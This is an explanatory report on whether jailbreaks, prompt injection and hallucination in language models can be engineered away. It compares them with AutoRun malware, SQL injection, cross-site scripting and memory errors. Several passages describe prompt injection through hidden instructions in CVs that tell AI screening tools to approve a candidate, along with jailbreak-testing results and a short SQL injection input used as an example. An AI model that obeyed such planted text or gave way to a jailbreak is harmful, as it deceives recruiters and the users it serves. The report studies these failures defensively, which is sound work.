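# Which kinds of AI failure are likely to be engineered away and which will persist

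## What it means for a failure to be engineered away

Engineering a failure away means changing tools or design so that the failure becomes impossible or very rare, without relying on each developer or user to take care. Software developers have long tried to do this, with mixed success, and their record bears on three failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These are jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give help it should refuse; prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that redirects the model; and hallucination, in which the model presents falsehoods as fact.

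One failure that was largely engineered away involved AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program automatically when somebody plugged in a USB drive or inserted a disc. Malicious software used it to spread from machine to machine. In February 2011 Microsoft sent out an update that changed how older versions of Windows treated USB drives, so the fix didn't depend on users learning to be careful with them. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May the company's removal tool was finding 59 per cent fewer infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74 per cent fewer on Windows Vista.

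Jailbreaks, by contrast, have become harder to find but have not been eliminated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023 and describes the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's testers found a way past the protections of every system. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

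### Three meanings of "solved"

Both examples concern a failure class, a group of failures that share one root cause, not a single bug or incident. In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lord, Cable and Zabierek urge software makers to ask how to prevent all similar defects instead of how to fix one. Repairing one program leaves the cause in place for the next programmer to run into. They cite Google's view that carefully designed programming tools can "in some cases practically eliminate" a kind of defect.

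People who call a failure class solved may mean that a fix exists, that most systems use it, or that the failure no longer does harm. With AutoRun, these stages were years apart. Microsoft announced the new behaviour for Windows 7 in April 2009 and, according to its *Autorun* page, offered it for older versions that August. But owners of older machines had to find and install the update themselves until February 2011, about a year and a half later, when Microsoft put it into the channel that reaches most computers. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained that Microsoft was cautious because AutoRun was "not a bug" but "a feature" that some customers and business partners depended on. According to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011), wide delivery led to 1.3 million fewer infections in the following three months than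 in the three before.

A fix's installed base is the existing systems it does not reach until someone changes or replaces them. For the AutoRun update, this included computers running Windows XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported little change in their infection rate. The rate also changed little on Windows 7, which had the new behaviour from the start. These two groups serve as a rough control. Infections hardly changed in either group but fell on the computers that the update changed, which is fairly good evidence that the update caused the fall.

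Infections continued after the update. AutoRun was only one of several ways these malware families spread, according to a Microsoft manager quoted in Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware*. The update also did not change AutoRun for CDs and DVDs, and Microsoft supplied a tool for customers who wanted to restore the old behaviour. A failure's residual rate is how often it still happens after the best available fix is in place. The 26 per cent of infections that remained on Vista only approximates this rate, because it mixes updated machines with others and includes infections that arrived by different routes. The rate on updated machines is needed to test the fix, and the total to judge whether the harm is over.

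Safeguards on language models also vary between products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of the testers' attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below about $14,000. They did jailbreak the other two, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Some leading products evidently have weaker safeguards than those already used in others.

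### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(next token | all tokens so far). A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model learns these probabilities in training, first from a very large body of text and then from examples and feedback that teach it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency. The model doesn't check requests against a list of forbidden ones, though developers can add separate filters around it.

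The model receives all its input as one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised. Tags mark which part came from whom, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) presents evidence that when a passage's tags and style disagree, the model relies on the style. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this problem. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing checks a sentence against the facts before the model outputs it.

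### The three AI failures

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. In a trivial case, a school sets up a homework tutor to give hints and never full answers, and a pupil invents a story that gets it to write out the full answer.

In a prompt injection, somebody plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that prompts a model to score each CV against the job requirements and then pastes in the CV. One candidate has added a line telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The line is hidden from the recruiter, but the model reads it and may follow it.

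Some job applicants hide instructions to AI screening tools in their resumes. In The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, described adding instructions that called him exceptionally well qualified. He received five interview invitations within days, and at least one recruiter rejected him after discovering the text. We can't tell from one case whether the hidden text earned him the invitations.

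*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the hiring-software company hireEZ, and its detector flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent. More than nine in ten of the flagged CVs contained no instruction, only hidden keywords such as lists of skills. Applicants were already using that trick to get past ordinary keyword searches in 2019, before screening by language models was common. The paper counts both kinds as prompt injection. If only text that poses as an instruction counts, its percentages imply roughly 140 CVs, or seven in every ten thousand.

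In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs flagged for hidden text peaked at about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, describes the practice as spreading fast, with numbers up sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The number of CVs with hidden text rose while their share fell because hireEZ was handling many more CVs. All these figures measure attempts, and the study gives no success rate because the team chose on ethical grounds not to test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision.

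A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model should have said that it did not know. However, developers mostly grade models on tests that award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still scores better, on average, than no answer. Kalai and colleagues caution against blaming word-by-word prediction for hallucinations, since people also produce one word at a time. In their analysis, fitting any model to the distribution of language produces errors, and models continue to guess because the grading rewards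 it.

The user causes a jailbreak, a third party causes a prompt injection, and nobody sets out to cause a hallucination. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, complained that many people use it to mean jailbreaking. Willison's later talk, *The Lethal Trifecta*, traces prompt injection to the way developers build applications by joining trusted instructions with untrusted input.

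A given failure rate is also more serious when someone is trying to cause the failure. A model that gets one birthday in a hundred wrong will keep making errors at about that rate as long as it is asked the same kinds of questions. But if a safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who finds something that works can then reuse it and share it with others.

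### Reasoning from past cases

A forecaster can predict whether these failures will last by studying the mechanism of each and the available fixes, or by looking at what became of similar failures. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called these the internal and external approaches to forecasting. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the first the "inside view", and the second has become known as the "outside view". The past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses are called the reference class.

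Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reports a podcast interview in which Kahneman explained where the idea came from. Some fifty years earlier, he had worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to need about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar groups had fared. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years, according to jasoncollins.blog's *The outside view*. The book took eight years. The specialist had already known how other groups had fared but had still made an estimate similar to everyone else's.

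The method that Kahneman and Tversky proposed keeps some room for what is particular to a case. A forecaster starts from the average of the class and moves towards their own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable:

forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Here r is 0 if impressions predict nothing and 1 if they predict perfectly. An editor who loves a manuscript, but whose enthusiasm has only been weakly correlated with sales, should forecast sales close to the average.

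The editor still has to choose which class to average: books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broader class supplies more cases, but they resemble the new book less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gave the example of a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, most of which are not dangerous, and to predators, most of which are. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency.

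The forecast for prompt injection depends on which older failures it is grouped with. It belongs with flaws in which a program mistakes data for commands, and one of its closest relatives there is SQL injection, which David C describes as now rarely seen in websites. It also belongs with confidence tricks, in which a forged message deceives a reader who has the power to act, and that comparison makes the outlook much worse. Both descriptions are accurate. More data might settle the choice of class when forecasting book sales, but it would not here. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. This report has only three predictions to make, and only a modest number of older failure classes have known outcomes. The best a forecaster can do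 is choose classes by features that plausibly drive the outcome, try more than one, and give less weight to any conclusion that flips when the class changes.

### What other evidence can add

Because there are few past cases, predictions have to rely heavily on evidence about the AI failures themselves. A proof can show that every system meeting certain conditions will sometimes fail in a particular way. But it applies only to systems that meet those conditions, and even they may fail so rarely that nobody minds.

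Experiments test particular attacks on particular systems. A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this much effort was not enough. FAR.AI's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol is of this second, weaker kind. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers the following month, mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

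Incident records cover real use, including attacks and carelessness, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Shostack would not write that computers were "infected because of AutoRun", only that they had malware that used AutoRun among other methods, because good data on how many attacks succeeded that way was probably impossible to get. Expert forecasts can combine all of these sources, but nobody can score them until their dates arrive. Until then, the main guide to how much to trust them is how accurate older forecasts were.

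## Software flaws removed by changing how programs are built

The American long-distance telephone network once sent its control signals as tones over the same lines as callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle. A caller who rang a toll-free number and played that tone into the handset made the distant exchange drop the call and wait for a new one. The caller could then play the tones for another number, while the billing system still recorded a toll-free call. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the hacker John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal made the 2,600-hertz tone.

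Schneier explains that AT&T could not end the fraud by changing some of the tones, making them more complicated or trying to keep them secret, because anyone who could speak on the line could also give commands on it. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, ended the fraud by carrying the commands on a separate channel that callers could not reach. The equipment that set up calls no longer responded to sounds on the voice line. The fraud lingered into the early 1990s, especially in Europe, where some lines still used tones.

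Engineers call the old arrangement in-band signalling. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, sees the same confusion of data with commands at the core of many security problems. Its example is an actor who read out a wedding vow that a colleague had slipped into his script, which raises the question of whether the vow was binding.

### SQL injection

Many programs keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by typing in a customer number. The simplest way to write this is to join the customer's input onto the end of a query:

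```
query = "SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = " + input
database.run(query)
```

If the customer types 42, the database returns customer 42's orders. But suppose the customer types `42 OR 1=1`. The database then receives this:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = 42 OR 1=1
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everybody's orders. In other programs the same mistake lets an attacker change records. The programmer meant the input to be a number, but the finished string doesn't show which part came from the programmer and which from the customer.

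The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer puts a question mark where the value belongs and passes the value separately:

```
database.run("SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", input)
```

The database works out the query's structure from the fixed text alone and treats whatever the customer typed as a single value. No customer has the number "42 OR 1=1", so an attacker who types that gets no records. Commands and data now travel separately, as they do in Signaling System 7.

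Programmers have known this remedy for a long time and still write the unsafe version. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a technical report from Google's security engineers, attributes this to the design of the function that runs the query. The function accepts any string, so safe and unsafe programs both build and work in ordinary use, and the developer has to remember the rule every time.

Google changed what the function accepts. In many programming languages every value has a type, such as number or string. The compiler, which translates the source code into a form that a machine can run, rejects code that passes a value of the wrong type. Google's engineers created a type called TrustedSqlString and changed their database functions to take only queries of that type. A developer can build one from text that is part of the program itself, or from a few other trusted sources such as configuration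 files, but not from a user's input:

```
q.append("SELECT item FROM orders WHERE customer = ")   // accepted
q.append(input)                                         // does not compile
```

If a developer makes the old mistake, the program now won't build. Developers can use the customer's input only by passing it as a parameter. This makes the database functions safe by construction, meaning that wherever developers use them, the dangerous operation either cannot be expressed or is always checked.

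The rule is stricter than necessary. The compiler would reject a query that includes user input even if the query were harmless because earlier code had confirmed that the input was a number. Kern accepts this because "safely constructed" is too vague for a compiler to check, whereas it can easily check whether a piece of text appears in the source code. The strictness rarely inconveniences developers, since parameters cover nearly everything they want to do with user input, and they can ask for a security review for the exceptions.

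In a 2024 overview of its secure-design work, Google reported that it started this effort in 2013 and had seen no SQL injection flaws since then in the hundreds of applications covered. The report covers only applications in Google's main shared code repository that use its large database systems, Spanner and F1, through the redesigned functions. It is also Google's account of its own products, and it can't include flaws that nobody found. But Google pays outsiders who report flaws, so a decade without a report is fairly good evidence. Over the same period, SQL injection stayed high on industry-wide lists of dangerous flaws.

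### Making safety a local question

Kern describes SQL injection as one instance of a more general problem. A risky operation is safe only if some condition, called its safety precondition, holds when the operation runs. Running a query requires that the query was constructed safely. Reading item i of a list requires that the list has an item i. Following a pointer, which is a stored memory address, requires that the address still holds valid data.

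These conditions are easy to state, but whether they hold can depend on distant parts of the program. Kern gives the example of a function, getWidgetsBy, that takes a search condition and pastes it into a query. The function is safe only if every piece of code that calls it supplies a safe condition. So getWidgetsBy is itself a risky operation, and any function that passes a condition to it may be one too. A reviewer may have to read the whole program to decide whether one query is safe.

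Sometimes the flaw appears in code that nobody has touched. In an example from Kern's earlier *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), a developer notices that a program never releases some of its memory and adds a line to release it. Another part of the program, which the developer may not know about, still uses that memory later. The new line looks reasonable and the old code was correct before the change, but together they create a security flaw.

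Large web applications can have hundreds of places where a coding mistake would create a security flaw. Suppose there are 500, and developers get each one right 99.5 per cent of the time. The chance that they get them all right is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent, and an attacker needs only one mistake. Training might raise the 99.5 per cent a little, but the number of places grows with the program. Testing also helps, though Kern repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that it can reveal bugs but never prove their absence.

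Kern's alternative is to confine risky operations to what he calls safe abstractions. A safe abstraction is a module, or self-contained part of a program, with two properties:

- Its public functions have no safety preconditions that the developers who use them must meet.
- Its own code guarantees the precondition of every risky operation inside it.

If every risky operation sits inside a module like this, the whole program is free of the flaw. Experts have to check only the modules, because the compiler checks the rest every time somebody changes the program.

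The idea comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Its basic notation is {P} S {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before statement S runs, condition Q holds afterwards. Proving a query safe would ordinarily take a chain of such claims through all the code that leads up to it. Kern instead attaches the condition to a type. The few functions that can create a TrustedSqlString must ensure that the condition holds, so any function that receives one can rely on it. It then remains only to prove that the programmer's own text is trusted and that joining two trusted strings gives another.

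This works only if risky operations stay inside the modules. At Google, automated checks block them everywhere else, and a developer who needs an exception must get an expert's approval. Kern says this is bearable only when developers almost never need exceptions, so somebody first has to supply safe modules for nearly everything they do. A small team maintains these modules for thousands of developers.

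The guarantee has gaps. Some languages, including Java, have features that let code outside a module alter its private data. A programmer could also get around TrustedSqlString by rebuilding a user's input one character at a time from letters that appear in the source code, since each letter would count as trusted. Kern reports that this isn't a significant problem at Google, because the method only has to protect well-meaning developers from their own mistakes. That is enough against SQL injection, where the attacker controls the input but doesn't write the program.

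### Cross-site scripting

Web pages also mix data and commands, because HTML, the language they are written in, allows a page to contain both text to display and scripts for the browser to run. If a forum inserts users' comments into its pages unchanged, an attacker can post a comment that contains a script, which is called cross-site scripting. The browser of every visitor who opens the page then runs the script with that visitor's access to the site.

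The usual defence is to escape the comment, which means replacing certain characters with codes so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as commands. This is harder to get right than a parameterised query because the correct escaping depends on where in the page the text will go, and the developer building the page may not know whether a colleague's code already cleaned the text before storing it. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes how Google moved these decisions into its tools. Page templates choose the escaping automatically, and a type called SafeHtml marks text that is safe to insert into a page. Google also proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, that lets the browser enforce a similar rule while the page runs.

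A decade before that article, Google typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024 the number was in the low single digits across all the applications built on its web frameworks, the shared code that handles the common parts of a web application. In a narrower figure from Google's overview, hundreds of complex applications built on its hardened frameworks together averaged less than one report a year over three years. Google Photos, which used these frameworks from the start, had never had a report.

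Older software also improved, but less. Google added the protections to existing applications, and over a decade cross-site scripting flaws in its core products fell by 90 per cent. Some of the remaining flaws come from old components that Google hasn't yet converted and exempts from the checks. So even in a company that controls all its code, the rate of remaining flaws depends partly on how much old code is still in use. Google introduced several protections over the same years, so the figures don't show how much of the fall is due to the new types alone.

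### Memory errors

Much operating-system software is written in C and C++, which give programmers direct control over memory. In C, an array, or list of items, is little more than the address where the items begin, with no record of how many there are. If a program tries to read item 50 of a 42-item array, it may read whatever lies beyond the end. If it writes there, an attacker may be able to take control of the program. Using memory after the program has released it can be just as dangerous.

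Adding the right check doesn't always protect a program, because the compiler may remove it. Kern shows a short C function that adds two non-negative numbers and uses the sum to pick an item from a 42-item array, after checking that the sum is neither negative nor too large. On most machines, a sum too big to store would wrap around to a negative number, which the check should catch. But the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows, so compilers may assume that it never does. On that assumption the sum can't be negative, so the widely used compiler gcc deletes the test for a negative sum as redundant. If the sum then wraps around to a negative number, the program reads outside the array.

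Memory-safe languages such as Java, Go and Rust store an array's length alongside its contents and check every request against it. If the requested item doesn't exist, the program reports an error or stops. Kern points out that the developer's mistake is still there, but it now causes an ordinary failure instead of a potential security hole. An attacker may still be able to crash a service this way.

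Java and Go prevent programs from using memory they have released by releasing it automatically, and only once nothing in the program refers to it. Rust's compiler works out how long each piece of data will exist and rejects any program that might refer to it afterwards. Low-level software sometimes needs operations that the compiler can't check, and Rust requires these to go inside blocks marked "unsafe", which reviewers can easily find.

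Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors accounted for 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

These percentages can fall simply because other kinds of flaw become more common. Google said in a September 2024 blog post that the share of memory-safety flaws in Android fell in 2023 while their number rose slightly. But the number also fell over the longer term. Android had 27 such flaws in 2024 by the time of the post, and Google projected 36 for the full year.

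Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and Google attributes the fall in memory-safety flaws to the age of that code. Most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the old ones. In Google's model, the density of flaws in code that is t years old is proportional to e^(−t/λ), where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. If λ is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e⁻², or about one seventh, as many flaws per line as new code. A broader study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would make the difference 3.4-fold. Either way, a team doesn't have to rewrite most of its old code, provided it keeps fixing the flaws found there and writes new code in a safe language.

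Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure comes from roughly 5 million lines with a single flaw, which the team caught before release. With only one flaw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines, assuming flaws occur at random. Even 1.1 is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

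A more serious problem is that the two figures may not be comparable, because the figure for C and C++ is historical, while most of the Rust is recent and people have had less time to find its flaws. One way to check how much this matters is to look at the unsafe blocks, which contain about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would hold about 200 flaws, but the team has found only one in all of its Rust. Even if it has missed nine flaws out of ten, Rust would still be far safer.

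The change also seems to have made the work easier. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Nobody assigned tasks to the two languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work developers chose to do in Rust. But a safer tool will spread much more easily if developers find it more convenient. Microsoft's AutoRun fix lacked this advantage because it removed a feature some customers relied on.

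### The falling cost of replacing old code

Leaving old code in place works less well for a program that keeps producing memory errors. Until recently its developers had little choice, because translating a large program into another language could take a team a year or more. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines into Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

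He began by working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it plan how long each piece of data should last. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which hadn't seen its reasoning, checked it for mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this first draft took about two days. None of it worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then getting Bun's existing tests to pass on every platform. Those tests were written in TypeScript, so they didn't have to be changed to check the Rust version.

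The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, and says the team would never have done it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and cut one test's memory use from 6,745 megabytes to 609. The translation also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

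One of the 19 shows how much defaults matter. The translation set a limit too low, which exposed an old mistake that could make the program write past the end of a list. The Rust version stopped instead of writing there, because Rust checks for this unless somebody deliberately avoids the check. Zig can make the same check, but the team had built Bun for macOS and Linux in a mode that leaves it out.

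Bun doesn't yet get the full benefit of Rust. Because Sumner asked for a close translation, about 4 per cent of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks. That is similar to Android's share, but much of it follows the patterns of the Zig code, and Sumner expects to reduce it. Bun also relies on large C and C++ components that he didn't translate, including its JavaScript engine. The project had unusually thorough tests, with more than a million individual checks. A team with poor tests could translate its code just as quickly but would find it much harder to tell whether the result was right.

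A team that doesn't want to change programming languages can try to prove that its existing program is safe. Such proofs used to take experts years. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that AI would make them far cheaper, and that a model's tendency to invent things would hardly matter here. The model still hallucinates, but a small program called a proof checker examines every step, and if it rejects the proof, the model has to try again.

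Ten months later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem did this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. In the process, it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than people could check by reading.

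The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs to these libraries. They show that each program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Ordinary testing could never show this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below that size.

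The guarantee doesn't extend to larger inputs, or to parts of a library that the test programs never reach. It applies to code compiled for a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it doesn't automatically carry over to the processors in most laptops and phones. It also depends on the researchers' models of the processor and Linux, and may not hold on a real machine if either model is wrong. The proofs don't show that a library does its job correctly, so one that always returned the wrong answer could still pass if it finished normally.

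## Software flaws and frauds that have lasted

Google has seen no SQL injection since 2013 in the applications it rebuilt, but the flaw is still common elsewhere. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains public catalogues of software flaws, ranks the most dangerous types each year. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, cross-site request forgery third and missing authorization fourth. The ranking draws on 39,080 records of flaws published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) listed no newer ranking as of 28 October 2026.

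In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is already logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login details automatically, so the other site may change a password or move money without the visitor's consent. The usual remedy is to give every genuine form a secret value that a malicious page cannot read or guess.

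Developers have had standard remedies for the top three flaws for well over a decade, but nobody has found a remedy for missing authorization that works for every program. A program has this flaw when it carries out a request without checking whether the person making it has permission.

### Known fixes that have not spread

Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, listed 13 flaws that should no longer appear in any carefully built software. Christey, who works at MITRE, proposed five tests for such a flaw:

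- Many other developers have already made the same mistake.
- Books and articles explain it.
- It is obvious to anyone who thinks about possible attacks.
- The simplest version of the attack works.
- Somebody could find it within five minutes.

A flaw had to pass the first two tests and at least two of the others. The standard rises over time. One type of flaw that was well known in 2007 would have been forgivable in 2001, because few developers had encountered it then.

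Sixteen years later, MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) listed 15 weaknesses that had been in every annual ranking since 2019. Lord and colleagues compared the two lists and concluded that most of the 13 remained "in one form or another". The exact number depends on how strictly one matches them. Five have a direct counterpart: buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), cross-site scripting, SQL injection, passwords built into the product, and directory traversal, in which a user supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. A few more fit only under a broad heading such as "improper authentication".

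Other flaws did drop out, including home-made encryption and remote file inclusion, in which an attacker gets a program written in the PHP language to load and run a file from elsewhere on the internet. Remote file inclusion was fourth on the 2007 list, which Christey ordered roughly by how common the flaws were. It is 28th on MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* list (2025). PHP's developers started blocking such remote files by default in late 2006, which probably helped.

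Christey also described how a product's flaws change as it ages. Researchers first find obvious mistakes in its main features. The developers rush out narrow repairs, and researchers find close variants that the repairs don't cover. Eventually the developers fix the common flaws systematically, leaving only rare or novel ones. In 2007 the leading web servers had reached that stage, while many internet telephone products were still at the first. A flaw can therefore disappear from one product after another and remain common overall, because new products and inexperienced developers keep arriving.

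Joe Jarzombek (2025), writing to a mailing list the day MITRE's ranking came out, noted that five of its 25 weaknesses were also on the original 2009 list. He asked at what point releasing software with one of them becomes negligence. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that "stubborn" types make up 41.5 per cent of the entries in the US agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA also blames the producers, and regards the problem as a failure of organisational culture more than a technical puzzle. The article notes that CISA's review doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges by software makers have achieved so little.

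### How SQL injection can be rare and still rank second

In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that SQL injection is rare in today's websites. By his account, researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults. His claim that the flaw is now rare is compatible with MITRE's ranking because the two measure different things.

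MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. MITRE counts the records for each weakness and averages their severity on a standard ten-point scale. It rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

```
frequency = (records − fewest) / (most − fewest)
severity  = (average severity − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
score     = frequency × severity × 100
```

Scott Helme, a web security researcher, downloaded the data and counted the records behind the ranking. The last column, from MITRE's list, gives the number of flaws in CISA's catalogue.

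| Weakness | Rank | Records | Known to have been exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7,303 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3,758 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 1,682 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | 2,190 | 0 |

Cross-site scripting has the most records, so its frequency score is 1, and SQL injection's is about 0.51. Request forgery has fewer records than missing authorization but ranks above it because its average severity is higher.

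The formula does not include how many websites run the affected software. A flaw in a plugin with fifty users adds one to the count, the same as a flaw in a program that runs on millions of computers. It also leaves out how many programs researchers examined without finding a flaw. Suppose they examine 1,000 web programs one year and find SQL injection in 200. Ten years later they examine 20,000 and find it in 1,000. The number of records has risen fivefold, while the share of programs with the flaw has fallen from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the 1,000 programs are also little used, the share of websites with the flaw will have fallen much further.

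Something similar has happened with WordPress, a free system for building websites that runs about 41.5 per cent of all sites, according to Swif (2026). Anyone can write a plugin for it, and several security companies now search these plugins for flaws. The Stack reports that one, Patchstack, issued 7,007 of the 48,185 flaw records published in 2025, far more than Microsoft or Google. Patchstack and its competitor Wordfence together account for more than 10,000, or over a fifth, according to daily.dev. The security researcher Patrick Garrity told The Stack that most of the year's cross-site scripting records came from WordPress plugins and older flaws.

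Plugins account for a smaller share of SQL injection flaws than of request forgery flaws. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counted 251 request forgery flaws and 109 SQL injection flaws in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would produce about 1,000 request forgery flaws, equal to 60 per cent of the number in MITRE's data, but only about 440 SQL injection flaws, or 12 per cent. These shares are rough because the two datasets cover different months. Many of the other SQL injection records are for small PHP applications that few organisations run, including sample projects for students.

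So SQL injection can be rare among websites and still rank second. David C doesn't give a measured rate, however, so "rarely seen" is an expert's judgement. The NCSC evidently still considers old, familiar flaws a problem. Its paper *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* takes up Christey's idea and aims to reduce flaws that are trivial to find and keep recurring.

Data on actual attacks offer some support for David C. SQL injection makes up nearly 10 per cent of all the records MITRE analysed but only about 2 per cent of the 182 exploited flaws examined in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026). The most exploited weakness, OS command injection, ranks only ninth on the main list. It occurs when a program passes a user's text to the operating system as a command. MITRE warns that defenders notice some attacks more easily than others. The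 data include no exploited request-forgery flaws, but this may mean only that nobody detected the attacks, because a forged request looks like a genuine one from a logged-in user.

Counting records can also understate harm. In 2023 a criminal group stole data from more than 2,000 organisations through an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, but that flaw is only one record in the catalogue.

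WordPress has long offered plugin authors a safe way to build queries, but it also accepts queries written as ordinary text. Patchstack attributes the remaining SQL injection flaws to these raw queries and to misuse of the available tools. Unlike Google, WordPress's maintainers don't control the programs that call their database functions, and many plugins would break if WordPress stopped accepting ordinary text.

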